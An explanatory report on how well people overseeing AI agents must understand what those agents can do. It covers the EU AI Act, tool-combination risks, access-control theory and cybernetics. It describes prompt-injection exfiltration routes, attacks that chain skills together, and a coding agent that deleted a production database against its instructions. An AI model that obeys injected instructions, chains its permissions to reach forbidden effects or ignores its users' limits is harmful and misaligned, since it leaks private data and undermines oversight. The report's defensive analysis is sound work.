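# Human Understanding of What an AI Agent Can Do as a Condition for Oversight

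## What an action surface is and what is claimed about overseeing it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that lets the model read or change something outside itself, such as a calendar, a database or a web page. The agent's action surface is the set of actions it can take given its tools, permissions and environment. Organisations use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and many make somebody responsible for checking the results. People disagree about how well that person needs to understand the action surface. European law treats some understanding as a precondition of oversight, while many engineering practices are designed to require less of it.

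### Agents and the people who oversee them

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns it into an agent. The model plans a step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next plan. An agent can therefore change its approach halfway through a task. This flexibility is much of what makes agents useful, but it also means nobody has written down in advance the sequence of actions a person would have to check.

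Some tools widen an agent's action surface (many writers call it the "action space") far more than others. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, contrasts general-purpose tools with narrow ones. A tool that clicks a mouse on a computer screen lets an agent do a wide range of tasks, whereas a single-purpose tool adds much less.

A list of an agent's tools still leaves out the environment they run in. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents in cloud computing systems inherit authority from the machine they run on. That machine may store passwords and access keys, connect to internal services, or have permission to alter a shared database. The agent gets this access through its tools, even if no one granted each permission individually. The same "run a script" tool can therefore do much more on a machine that stores the keys to a company's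 customer records than on an empty one.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. Oversight succeeds when it makes harms rarer or less severe. In this report, a reviewer is anyone who approves, monitors or audits an agent. Some reviewers correct single outputs as they appear, and others study weeks of records and then have the system redesigned. The reviewer and the user can be different people. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while staff watch the conversations for signs of danger.

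A reviewer predicts what the system will do using a mental model, an internal picture of how the system behaves. A mental model can give the right answer about what matters without being detailed, and detail doesn't guarantee that it is right.

### Permission, reach and tendency

A mental model of an agent might describe what the agent is allowed to do, what it could bring about, or what it tends to do. People easily confuse these, and a reviewer can be right about one and badly mistaken about another.

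Permission is the easiest of them to work with, because somebody sets it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines permission in terms of "consequential actions", which are operations that can change a resource under the organisation's control or have a material effect on the world outside. Any consequential action the rules don't mention is forbidden. In one example, a trading agent loses the authority to execute trades when the evidence for its reliability weakens, but it may still analyse markets and make recommendations.

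Reach is wider, because an agent's reachable effects are everything it could bring about by combining actions, including effects that no single tool's description covers. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, gives a simple example. An agent that is allowed to send email, but not to take some other action, emails a person and persuades them to take that action. The forbidden action happens even though every step the agent took was permitted. The trading agent could get around its limits in the same way if its human colleagues follow every recommendation without checking it.

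Tendency is what the agent actually does across the situations it meets. The word "permitted" is ambiguous here, because it can refer to what the users allow or to what the system allows. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites a coding agent that wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. The users had forbidden this, but the system let the command through. Unlike withholding access, which protects the database whatever the agent tends to do, an instruction protects it only as far as the agent tends to follow instructions.

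Each of these requires a different kind of evidence. An administrator can read access settings off a screen. Testers can sample tendencies, but only under the conditions they think to try. Nobody can look up reach the way they can look up access settings, so someone has to work it out. A reviewer who has watched an agent behave well for six months has learned a lot about its tendencies under the conditions of that period, but possibly very little about its reach.

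### An example agent

Imagine an ordinary AI office assistant that works for one employee of a company and has four tools. It can read the employee's inbox, read the company's file store, fetch web pages, and send email from the employee's account. It has no tool for deleting messages, editing files or making payments. The employee might ask it to find last quarter's sales figures, check a supplier's current prices online and send a colleague a summary. The assistant would choose the order in which to read, fetch and send. Its reviewer, a member of the company's IT staff, can see a log of the tools it has called and can switch off any of the four.

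The claim that oversight depends on understanding comes in three strengths, which differ greatly in how much the reviewer needs to know about the assistant to do that job.

### Three strengths of the claim

The most demanding version of the claim is that overseers need a complete mental model of what the system can do. Reviewers cannot watch for an action they do not know exists, and an attacker, or an agent working hard at a badly chosen goal, may find the action everyone overlooked. With a complete model, nobody has to decide beforehand which gaps in their knowledge are harmless. *The Loss of Control Playbook* partly reflects this view. It recommends considering every action that an "affordance" (roughly, an opportunity for action that the agent's surroundings offer) could enable, though it also recommends limiting what the agent has permission to do.

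A more moderate version requires only that the overseer's model be adequate for the harms at stake. The model can leave out a lot, as long as it never misleads the overseer about the distinctions that matter for the task. A formal test can make this condition precise. This fits how people supervise most things. For example, a bank manager needs to know who can open the vault, but not everything each clerk could do with the office supplies.

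The fullest statement of this position comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that. Their answer has four parts, all of them necessary:

- causal power, meaning that the person can really change what the system does or what follows from it;
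- epistemic access, meaning "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation";
- self-control, meaning that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

Epistemic access requires the person to understand what the system is doing and what state it is in, the risks and benefits involved, the ways they could intervene, and what each intervention would lead to. Sterz and colleagues say explicitly that someone can be unsure or ignorant about parts of the situation and still have enough epistemic access, as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

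The condition requires only that knowledge be sufficient, which is hard to deny but also hard to apply, since Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge a given setting requires. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how reviewers with more or less knowledge perform. Ditz and colleagues later took up the condition, warning that people without epistemic access may fail to detect malfunctions, and Gaube and colleagues made understanding, together with control, a precondition for intervening at all. However, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote all three papers, so the agreement among them is weaker support than agreement among three independent teams would be.

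A more serious difficulty for the adequate-model claim is that somebody must already have a fair idea of what an agent could bring about before they can judge that some detail about it is irrelevant to the harms at stake. That person need not be the reviewer. An engineer could survey the action surface once and give the reviewer a simplified picture to use for as long as it stayed true. Whether this division of labour is sound depends on how good the survey was and how often the surface changes.

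The least demanding version is that oversight can work without such a mental model, through testing, automated checks and limits on damage. This is attractive because these methods don't require people to take in more information as agents get faster and gain more tools. Shavit and colleagues lean this way in much of their advice. They recommend testing an agent end to end in conditions as close to real use as possible, and having a second AI system read the first one's reasoning and actions, because people may not have time to go through the logs. They acknowledge that tests miss rare conditions, and that malicious text that hijacks the agent may also hijack the automated monitor that reads it.

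It is also unclear whether the no-model claim removes the need for understanding or only moves it. A spending limit on one account works only if whoever set it knew which other accounts the agent could use. That is much less to know than everything the agent might do, which may be the point, but it is still knowledge of the action surface. Under the definition from Gaube and colleagues, a sealed-off agent that nobody monitors is not under human oversight, even if it is safe. Part of the disagreement is about whether oversight has to provide the safety or whether other parts of the system can.

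How much understanding a reviewer needs may depend on what the oversight is for. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that designers should prioritize the overseer's understanding when the aim is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, and that limited understanding may matter less when the aim is better performance. In its drone-crash experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. These self-reports bear on who will accept responsibility, but they are weak evidence of whether a better-informed person would have prevented the crash.

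### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to turn the claim into a legal duty. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of certain products, as well as systems for sensitive uses such as education, employment and the administration of justice. During drafting, lawmakers moved away from the claim that overseers need a complete model of what a system can do.

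The European Commission's proposal of April 2021, quoted in the *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), called for overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. In January 2022 the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, circulated a compromise draft. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that the changes to this paragraph were meant partly to keep the technical requirements "not too excessive". The text now in force, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply the system so that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Replacing "fully" with "properly" and adding "relevant" weakens the requirement, but less than it seems to, because the 2021 draft already qualified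 it with "as appropriate to the circumstances".

Sterz and colleagues read this requirement and a neighbouring one, about interpreting the system's output correctly, as the legal counterpart of epistemic access. They also point out that the list of things an overseer must be able to do omits the system's inputs, which can matter as much as its outputs.

The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation pushed the high-risk rules back. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

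Even then, many agents will fall outside it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The office assistant probably would not be high-risk while it summarised sales figures, but probably would be if the company had it screen job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the article suits agents. It presupposes that overseers can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse what the agent does, and they consider both difficult when a system acts quickly and sometimes irreversibly. They also find the duties unevenly spread. Providers must design for oversight, while the companies that use the systems must assign competent people to it but have no clear obligation to implement the provider's measures.

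The legal scholar Melanie Fink organises the requirements of Article 14 around three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and the environment they work in. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that she warns against using the overseer's presence as an excuse to relax other safeguards. Comprehension is therefore one requirement among several, and the law was never meant to rely on the overseer alone.

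### OpenAI's advice in 2023

Shavit and colleagues were writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model and agents could complete only a limited range of real tasks. One of their seven recommended practices was to constrain the agent's action space and require human approval for the most serious decisions, such as a large and irreversible payment. They proposed prohibiting some actions entirely and making agents stop after a set period until a person reviewed and reauthorised them.

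Shavit and colleagues saw that approval also depends on the user's understanding. The company running the agent has to make sure that users know enough to understand what they are approving, and a user with many approvals to get through will give each one less thought. The paper listed this among its open questions and offered no solution. Shavit and colleagues also expected fixed restrictions to become less effective as agents grew more capable, since a capable agent might get a forbidden result by a permitted route. Their main suggestion for that case was strong network controls, so that the agent could reach the outside world only through monitored channels. Such controls also give reviewers a smaller action surface to understand.

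## Working out what an agent can do from the tools it has

A reviewer who wants to know what an agent can do will usually start from its list of tools, since the list is short and already written. If the agent has only a few narrow tools, a patient reviewer can work out most of the effects that matter from the list. The method fails if even one tool can run arbitrary programs, and such tools are becoming common.

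### Counting the tools

*How are AI agents used?*, by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, was the largest study of agent tools when it appeared in March 2026. Stein studied tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Developers publish these tools in small programs called "MCP servers", each containing one or more tools. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers, mostly from the code-sharing site GitHub, and used a language model to discard those that weren't real. That left 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers.

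The language model then classified the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also separated narrow tools from general-purpose ones, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. Human experts who labelled samples agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, but 72% on generality.

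Stein estimated from downloads that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%. These trends overlap heavily, because 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved some ability to act, such as controlling a browser or running code. Between January 2025 and February 2026, downloads grew more than a hundredfold, and the number of public tools grew 36-fold from about 4,900.

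AI systems now help build many of these tools. In January 2025, 6% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance in their first month, and by February 2026 the share was 62%. Stein looked for traces such as a coding agent credited as co-author of a change. A developer who pastes in code from a chat window leaves no such trace, so the real share is probably higher.

The usage figures are less reliable than the counts of tools. They are based on downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the server. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a browser server has twenty tools for clicking and typing and one for reading a page. Each installation counts as twenty uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads. Browser and computer control drove much of the rise, so the 65% figure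 may well overstate how often agents act. The upward trend is easier to believe, since it also appears among servers from registered companies, where action tools went from 21% to 71%.

Tools that companies build for private use are missing altogether. Stein also notes that the method can track how common general-purpose tools are but cannot classify what agents do with them.

### From a list of tools to a list of effects

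Under Stein's scheme, three of the office assistant's four tools (reading the inbox, reading the file store and fetching web pages) would be perception tools, and only sending email would be an action. A reviewer could easily conclude that only outgoing email needs watching.

Fetching a web page also sends information out, because the assistant has to transmit the page's address, and an address can contain almost any text. If the assistant requests a page on a stranger's website and the address ends in a customer's name and phone number, the site's owner can read both in its logs. The assistant therefore has two private sources and two outward channels, so private data can leave in four ways.

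| Private source | Out by email | Out by web request |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | The assistant forwards or quotes a message to an outsider | The assistant puts text from a message into an address it fetches |
| File store | The assistant pastes a file's contents into an email | The assistant puts a file's contents, piece by piece, into addresses it fetches |

No tool's description mentions any of these routes. Their number also grows faster than the number of tools, because it is the number of sources multiplied by the number of channels. If the company adds a calendar tool that can read appointments and invite outside guests, the calendar is both a source and a channel. The assistant then has three of each, and the four routes become nine.

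Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that such routes are easy to exploit when an agent with access to private data and a way to send data out is also exposed to untrusted content. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's. The office assistant reads strangers' text whenever it opens the inbox or a web page, so an attacker doesn't need access to the company's systems and can send the employee an email asking the assistant to pass on some files. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, and says that vendors usually responded by blocking the route used to send the data out.

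Combining tools can have effects other than leaks. Many online services treat a visit to an emailed link as confirmation of a request, so an assistant that can read email and fetch pages may be able to confirm a subscription or a change of account details. Both tools would count as perception tools, yet together they can change something in the outside world.

Source-and-channel analysis is worth doing for this assistant because it fits on one sheet of paper and shows the IT reviewer that switching off email would close only two of the four ways out. It covers one serious kind of harm fairly completely, but not everything the assistant could bring about, since an email can also persuade a colleague to do something.

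### Adding a general-purpose tool

Now suppose the company gives the assistant a shell, a text interface for running programs, on a machine with network access. This adds only one line to the tool list, but the sources now include every file the assistant's account can read on that machine. Those files may include stored passwords, which may give access to other systems. The channels now include every kind of connection a program on the machine can make. The assistant can also write its own program if no installed one does what it needs.

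The reviewer could keep adding rows and columns to the table but would never know whether it was complete, and a more capable model might find uses for the shell that nobody had listed. Whatever those uses are, anything this account can read could go anywhere this machine can connect. That one statement is a better guide to the worst case than a long, incomplete list. However, it doesn't help a reviewer distinguish an assistant compiling sales figures from one copying the customer database, because it covers both.

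Stein similarly contrasts a cryptocurrency transfer tool, whose risks are plain, with a browser tool, which can download a file somebody needs or malware. A company can allow or block the transfer tool outright, but somebody has to review the particular use of the browser. Stein expects this review to become laborious as general-purpose tools spread.

Even the list of tools may be hard to determine. Willison called ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful", and wrote more than 2,000 words on what he had worked out about it so far. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment in which agents start with no fixed list. They search an index of 5,571 working tools from 204 applications, including Gmail and GitHub, and load those that seem relevant to the task. A reviewer could look up which tools such an agent had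 already used, but the agent could use any tool in the index next.

### The access matrix

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s, when several users often shared one computer. System designers wanted to know whether a user who gave away some access might lose control over who got it next. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) stated this question precisely and showed that there is no general method for answering it.

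Their model keeps all permissions in a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, which is anything that can act, such as a user or a running program. Each column is an object, such as a file, and subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object. A small piece of the office assistant's matrix might look like this.

| | Price list | Customer records |
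|---|---|---|
| Employee | own, read | own, read |
| Assistant | read | (none) |

The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a short series of basic operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

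In this model, a command "leaks" a right if it puts the right into a cell that did not already contain it. A matrix is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can lead to such a leak. Owners can always give their own rights away, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. The check then covers only whether anyone else could pass the right on.

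Commands that seem harmless can together let an agent do something it wasn't meant to do. Suppose the company's file system lets anyone who can read a file make a copy, which they then own, and lets owners share their files. The assistant is only allowed to read the price list, but it can copy the list and give an outsider the right to read the copy. A person can spot this two-step chain, but with hundreds of commands, the shortest chain might be thousands of steps long.

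### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always correctly determine, for an arbitrary set of commands and an arbitrary starting access matrix, whether a given right can leak. Their proof shows that an access matrix can simulate any computer program.

It uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states. Its rules specify, for each state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state.

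Harrison and colleagues turn a machine into an access matrix by representing each tape cell as a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Each subject also has a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell under the head has another right that stands for the machine's current state, and the last subject has a right called "end".

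Each rule of the machine becomes a command. For example, under one rule, a machine that is in state *q* and reads the symbol X writes Y, moves left and enters state *p*. The matching command checks that one subject owns the next and that the second subject holds *q* and X. It then replaces X with Y, deletes *q*, and gives *p* to the first subject. For a tape that reads W, X, Y, Z with the head on the second cell, the change looks like this.

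| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, *p* |
| 2 | X, *q* | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

If the head moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject to serve as the next cell. At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right leaks could therefore always tell whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

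Creating new subjects gives the imitation machine its unlimited tape. Without creation, the number of possible matrices is finite, and a computer could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many to try, since three kinds of right, ten subjects and a hundred objects already allow 2 to the power of 3,000 matrices. Harrison and colleagues showed that answering the question without creation is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the system.

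### Systems simple enough to predict

Some restricted systems do have a general answer. Harrison and colleagues found one for "mono-operational" systems, in which each command performs a single basic operation. Such a command cannot both create an object and attach a right to it, so creating many objects doesn't help cause a leak. This limits the length of the shortest route to a leak. In a system with three kinds of right, two subjects and four objects, the limit is 46 commands before the one that leaks. An algorithm can check every route up to that length.

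Harrison and colleagues acknowledged that the restriction is too tight for real systems. Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations. The main theorem still holds, but Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original paper's account of how hard the mono-operational case is, and supplied a corrected proof. They also repaired an argument about whether a right to one particular object can leak, and showed that this narrower question is undecidable too.

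A more useful exception, the take-grant model, appeared in the same year. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented this system, in which an algorithm can decide the question in time proportional to the size of the system. Subjects and objects are points, and rights are labelled arrows between them. If one subject has the "take" right over another, it can copy any right the other holds. If it has the "grant" right over another, it can pass on any right of its own. Subjects can also create new points and give up rights, and the model has no other rules.

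Because there are so few rules, a computer can work out whether the assistant could ever gain a right by following the arrows in the present diagram. Suppose every point is a subject and the assistant does not yet have the right to read the payroll. It can get that right if some subject already has it and a chain of take and grant arrows connects that subject to the assistant. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because two cooperating subjects can create a go-between that carries rights the other way.

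Later researchers tried to work out which systems an algorithm can analyse. One of them, Ravi Sandhu, includes a 1988 paper on "acyclic attenuating schemes" in the reading list *The safety problem in access control*. Roughly, such schemes stop different kinds of subject from creating each other in a loop, and a subject that creates another of its own kind cannot give the new subject more rights than it has itself. A company could apply the same rules to an agent that starts other agents.

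In each of these cases, the designer limits what the system can express to make its behavior more predictable. A company that gives its assistant a shell makes the assistant more expressive but less predictable, often without realizing it.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but it does not show that any particular system is unpredictable. Harrison and colleagues compare it to the result that no algorithm can decide, for every grammar, whether some sentence in it has two readings. People still write grammars for programming languages and prove that they are unambiguous. A designer can likewise aim for a protection system that people can analyse.

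None of the office assistant's four tools changes anybody's permissions, so it is trivial to show that no right can leak, and the theorem does not explain why the assistant is hard to understand. Private data can still leave in four ways, because the assistant already has permission to read the data and to send messages. The access matrix records who may do what but does not track information after somebody has read it, so a reviewer who audited only the permissions would find no problem.

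The theorem is relevant when an agent can change the permissions themselves, for example by sharing files, creating accounts, or starting other agents and giving them access. Even then, it concerns the worst case over all possible sequences of commands. An actual agent may never try the sequence that leaks, but it would still be able to.

### Scoring the surface

When nobody can list all the effects, an organisation might still want a number to compare the risk of different configurations. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed such a measure for ordinary software in the 2000s. They define a system's attack surface as the resources in it that an attacker can use to cause damage. It differs from the action surface, which covers everything an agent can do whether or not an attacker is involved.

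Manadhata and Wing divide the resources into methods (the functions through which data enters or leaves), channels (the connections an attacker can use) and data (stored items such as files). They score each resource by dividing its damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A function that runs with an administrator's privileges has more damage potential than one that runs with an ordinary user's. They then total the scores separately for methods, channels and data.

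The scores below are invented to show how the calculation would work for the office assistant. The attacker is a stranger outside the company.

| Resource | Damage potential | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: read inbox | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Method: read file store | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Method: fetch web page | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Method: send email | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Channel: email | 2 | 1 | 2 |
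| Channel: web | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Data: mailbox | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Data: file store | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The totals are 7.5 for methods, 3 for channels and 3 for data. Reading the inbox contributes most, which makes sense because any stranger can put text there. If the company removed the tool for sending email, the total for methods would fall to 5.5. This is a reasonable way to compare two versions of the same assistant, and it may prompt someone to ask whether each tool is worth the risk it adds.

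The totals depend on the scores, though, and another analyst could defend quite different ones. A bigger problem is that the metric adds up contributions one at a time. If the shell has a damage potential of 5 and an effort of 2, it adds 2.5 and brings the total for methods to 10. Three weather services that each score 1 on both measures would add 3, so the assistant with the weather services would look riskier than the one with the shell. The sum also leaves out what tools can do together. An agent with both the inbox and the email tool can send out what it has read. The sum would be the same if the two tools belonged to separate agents that could not exchange anything, even though neither agent could then do this.

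### Effects that arise from combined tools

Since early 2026, several research groups have directly studied combined effects in agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model, which consists of the agent's set of capabilities and rules of the form "these capabilities together produce that one". One rule for the office assistant would be that reading the inbox and sending email together make it possible to send private messages to an outsider. To find everything the agent can reach, a computer applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears.

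Spera uses this to prove that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities. One agent has the first, another has the second, and combining the two produces the third, which is forbidden. Neither agent can reach the forbidden capability alone, but a system that contains both can. Spera concedes that security researchers have known about this effect for decades. The result still matters to anyone who approves tools one at a time, because checking each tool separately, however carefully, cannot rule out unsafe combinations.

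The calculation is fast, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule list. The 1976 theorem does not apply because the problem is narrower. The set of capabilities is fixed, nothing new comes into existence, and an agent never loses a capability once it has one.

Spera also claims that it is very hard to check whether a given set of capabilities is a *minimal* unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe if it loses any single member. This claim looks wrong, because the check only requires running the fast calculation once on the whole set and once with each member left out in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be impractical, though. If a forbidden effect needs one capability from each of twenty pairs, there are more than a million such sets.

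The method also assumes that someone has written down every rule for how tools combine, which for the office assistant means knowing that a web address can carry data. An analyst who missed that would still get a fast and exact answer, but it would omit two of the four routes. Spera's employer has a commercial interest in the approach, which is the subject of a provisional patent.

Other researchers have described the same failure in working systems. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a case with a database reader and a tool for updating GitHub projects. Each tool passes a security check because neither can both read sensitive data and send it outside, but an agent that uses one after the other can do both. Jiang, Yang and colleagues call this "permission laundering" in *ChainCaps* (2026). They tested five leading models on 82 tasks with no enforced limits on where data could flow, and attacks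 succeeded between 25% and 68% of the time, depending on the model.

The problem may get worse in agents that modify themselves. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that such systems are likely to develop through a "ratchet", in which new versions of an agent inherit and combine the tools of earlier ones and almost never lose any. The survey does not measure how often this happens.

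The best evidence on how common dangerous combinations are comes from "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a new task. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. They listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. They found 651 skills that contained none of these combinations on their own, but 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills contained at least one.

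In a sample of 200 of these matches, which two language models marked before a person audited them, only about 18% were real risks. Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4% of all the pairs, or more than 8,000, are risky. Checking each skill alone would have missed all of them.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, used a stricter test on 13,598 ClawHub skills that had passed the marketplace's security review. They built a graph of how data could move between skills, connecting two skills only if the agent could see the first skill's output and supply it to the second, and the second accepted that type of data. A program then searched the graph for paths from private or untrusted data to a dangerous operation and found 612 insecure combinations. When the researchers tried them on nine pairings of agent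 software and language model, the combinations worked 79% of the time on average.

One combination joins two skills that contain nothing malicious. The first reads projects on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and the second installs and runs software. A stranger posts instructions in a public comment on a project. The agent reads the comment with the first skill and uses the second to install the stranger's program.

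The two studies differ widely on how common the problem is. Wang and colleagues estimate that it affects one pair of skills in twenty-five, whereas Li and colleagues found 612 combinations in a collection with about 92 million possible pairs. Much of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Wang and colleagues counted any two skills that together have a dangerous set of abilities. Li and colleagues required a workable path for the data, searched for only four kinds of violation, and capped the number of connections from each output to keep the graph manageable. Their 612 combinations are therefore better read as confirmed cases than as an estimate of the total.

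Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would carry out a dangerous request to download and run a program. Among three Anthropic models with the same skills, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the program but did not run it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison that kept the request the same and varied only the skills, models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines what an agent can do, and the model's disposition determines whether the agent does it. The result without skills probably also has a simpler explanation: the tools in the tests included a shell, which can download and run a program without any skill.

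## When a simplified mental model is accurate enough

A reviewer who cannot list everything an agent could do must rely on a simplified model of it. Some simplifications are harmless, but others leave the reviewer mistaken when accuracy matters most. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, asked whether a controller needs any model of what it controls. Engineers studying aircraft cockpits later worked out how to test whether a simplified model is good enough.

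### The law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" is the number of different states something can be in, often counted in bits, so that each doubling adds one. If every disturbance needs its own countermeasure, a regulator needs at least as many countermeasures as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula:

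V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here E stands for the outcome the regulator is meant to keep steady, D for the disturbances and R for the regulator's responses. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a thick wall absorbs changes in the weather. With sixteen disturbances (4 bits), four responses (2 bits) and no buffering, there will be at least four different outcomes (2 bits).

The office assistant's reviewer can switch each of four tools on or off, which gives sixteen settings, while the assistant can go wrong in far more than sixteen ways. But one setting can prevent several failures. Switching off email stops the assistant from emailing out the price list or the payroll. The law of requisite variety seems to imply that the reviewer has too few settings, but it assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different results, which is often untrue in oversight.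 *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as a general truth may overlook good options.

At a minimum, the law still requires the reviewer to be able to tell apart situations that call for different responses, but it doesn't require the reviewer to tell apart everything the agent might do.

### The good regulator theorem

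Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later made a stronger claim about models in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They prove something much weaker than the title, which would seem to settle whether overseers need a model. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

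Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in various states and a regulator that responds to each. The state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They quantify this by the outcome's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. An invented example is a regulator that controls the temperature of a room.

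| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

The best regulator heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather, so the room is always at 20°.

To prove this, suppose the best regulator sometimes did nothing in mild weather and sometimes cooled, giving two different temperatures. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the response that led to the more common of the two, so it wasn't the best regulator. All the responses that the best regulator uses in any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome. A simpler regulator can always use one of them, which makes its response a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator like this a model of the system.

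This is a very minimal kind of model. Different states can share a response, so if one response gave 20° in all weathers, a regulator that always used it would count as a model even though it carried no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may work equally well without being models, but consider them unnecessarily complex. They also point out that people can produce a model without intending to, by improving a regulator. Having a model doesn't require consciousness either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) observes that a thermostat has a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, and nobody concludes that it is conscious.

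### Criticisms and repairs

John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about the theory of agents, argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the title and summary of the theorem's original paper are badly misleading. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, but a real reviewer sees only a log. A regulator that copies its input to its output would also count as a model of an enormously complicated system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

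A predictable outcome can also be bad. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them works only some of the time, so a regulator can make the outcome most predictable by leaving them dirty. Wentworth replies that one can redefine the outcome so that minimising entropy amounts to pursuing any goal one likes. The mathematics still holds with that change, but someone has to choose the goal.

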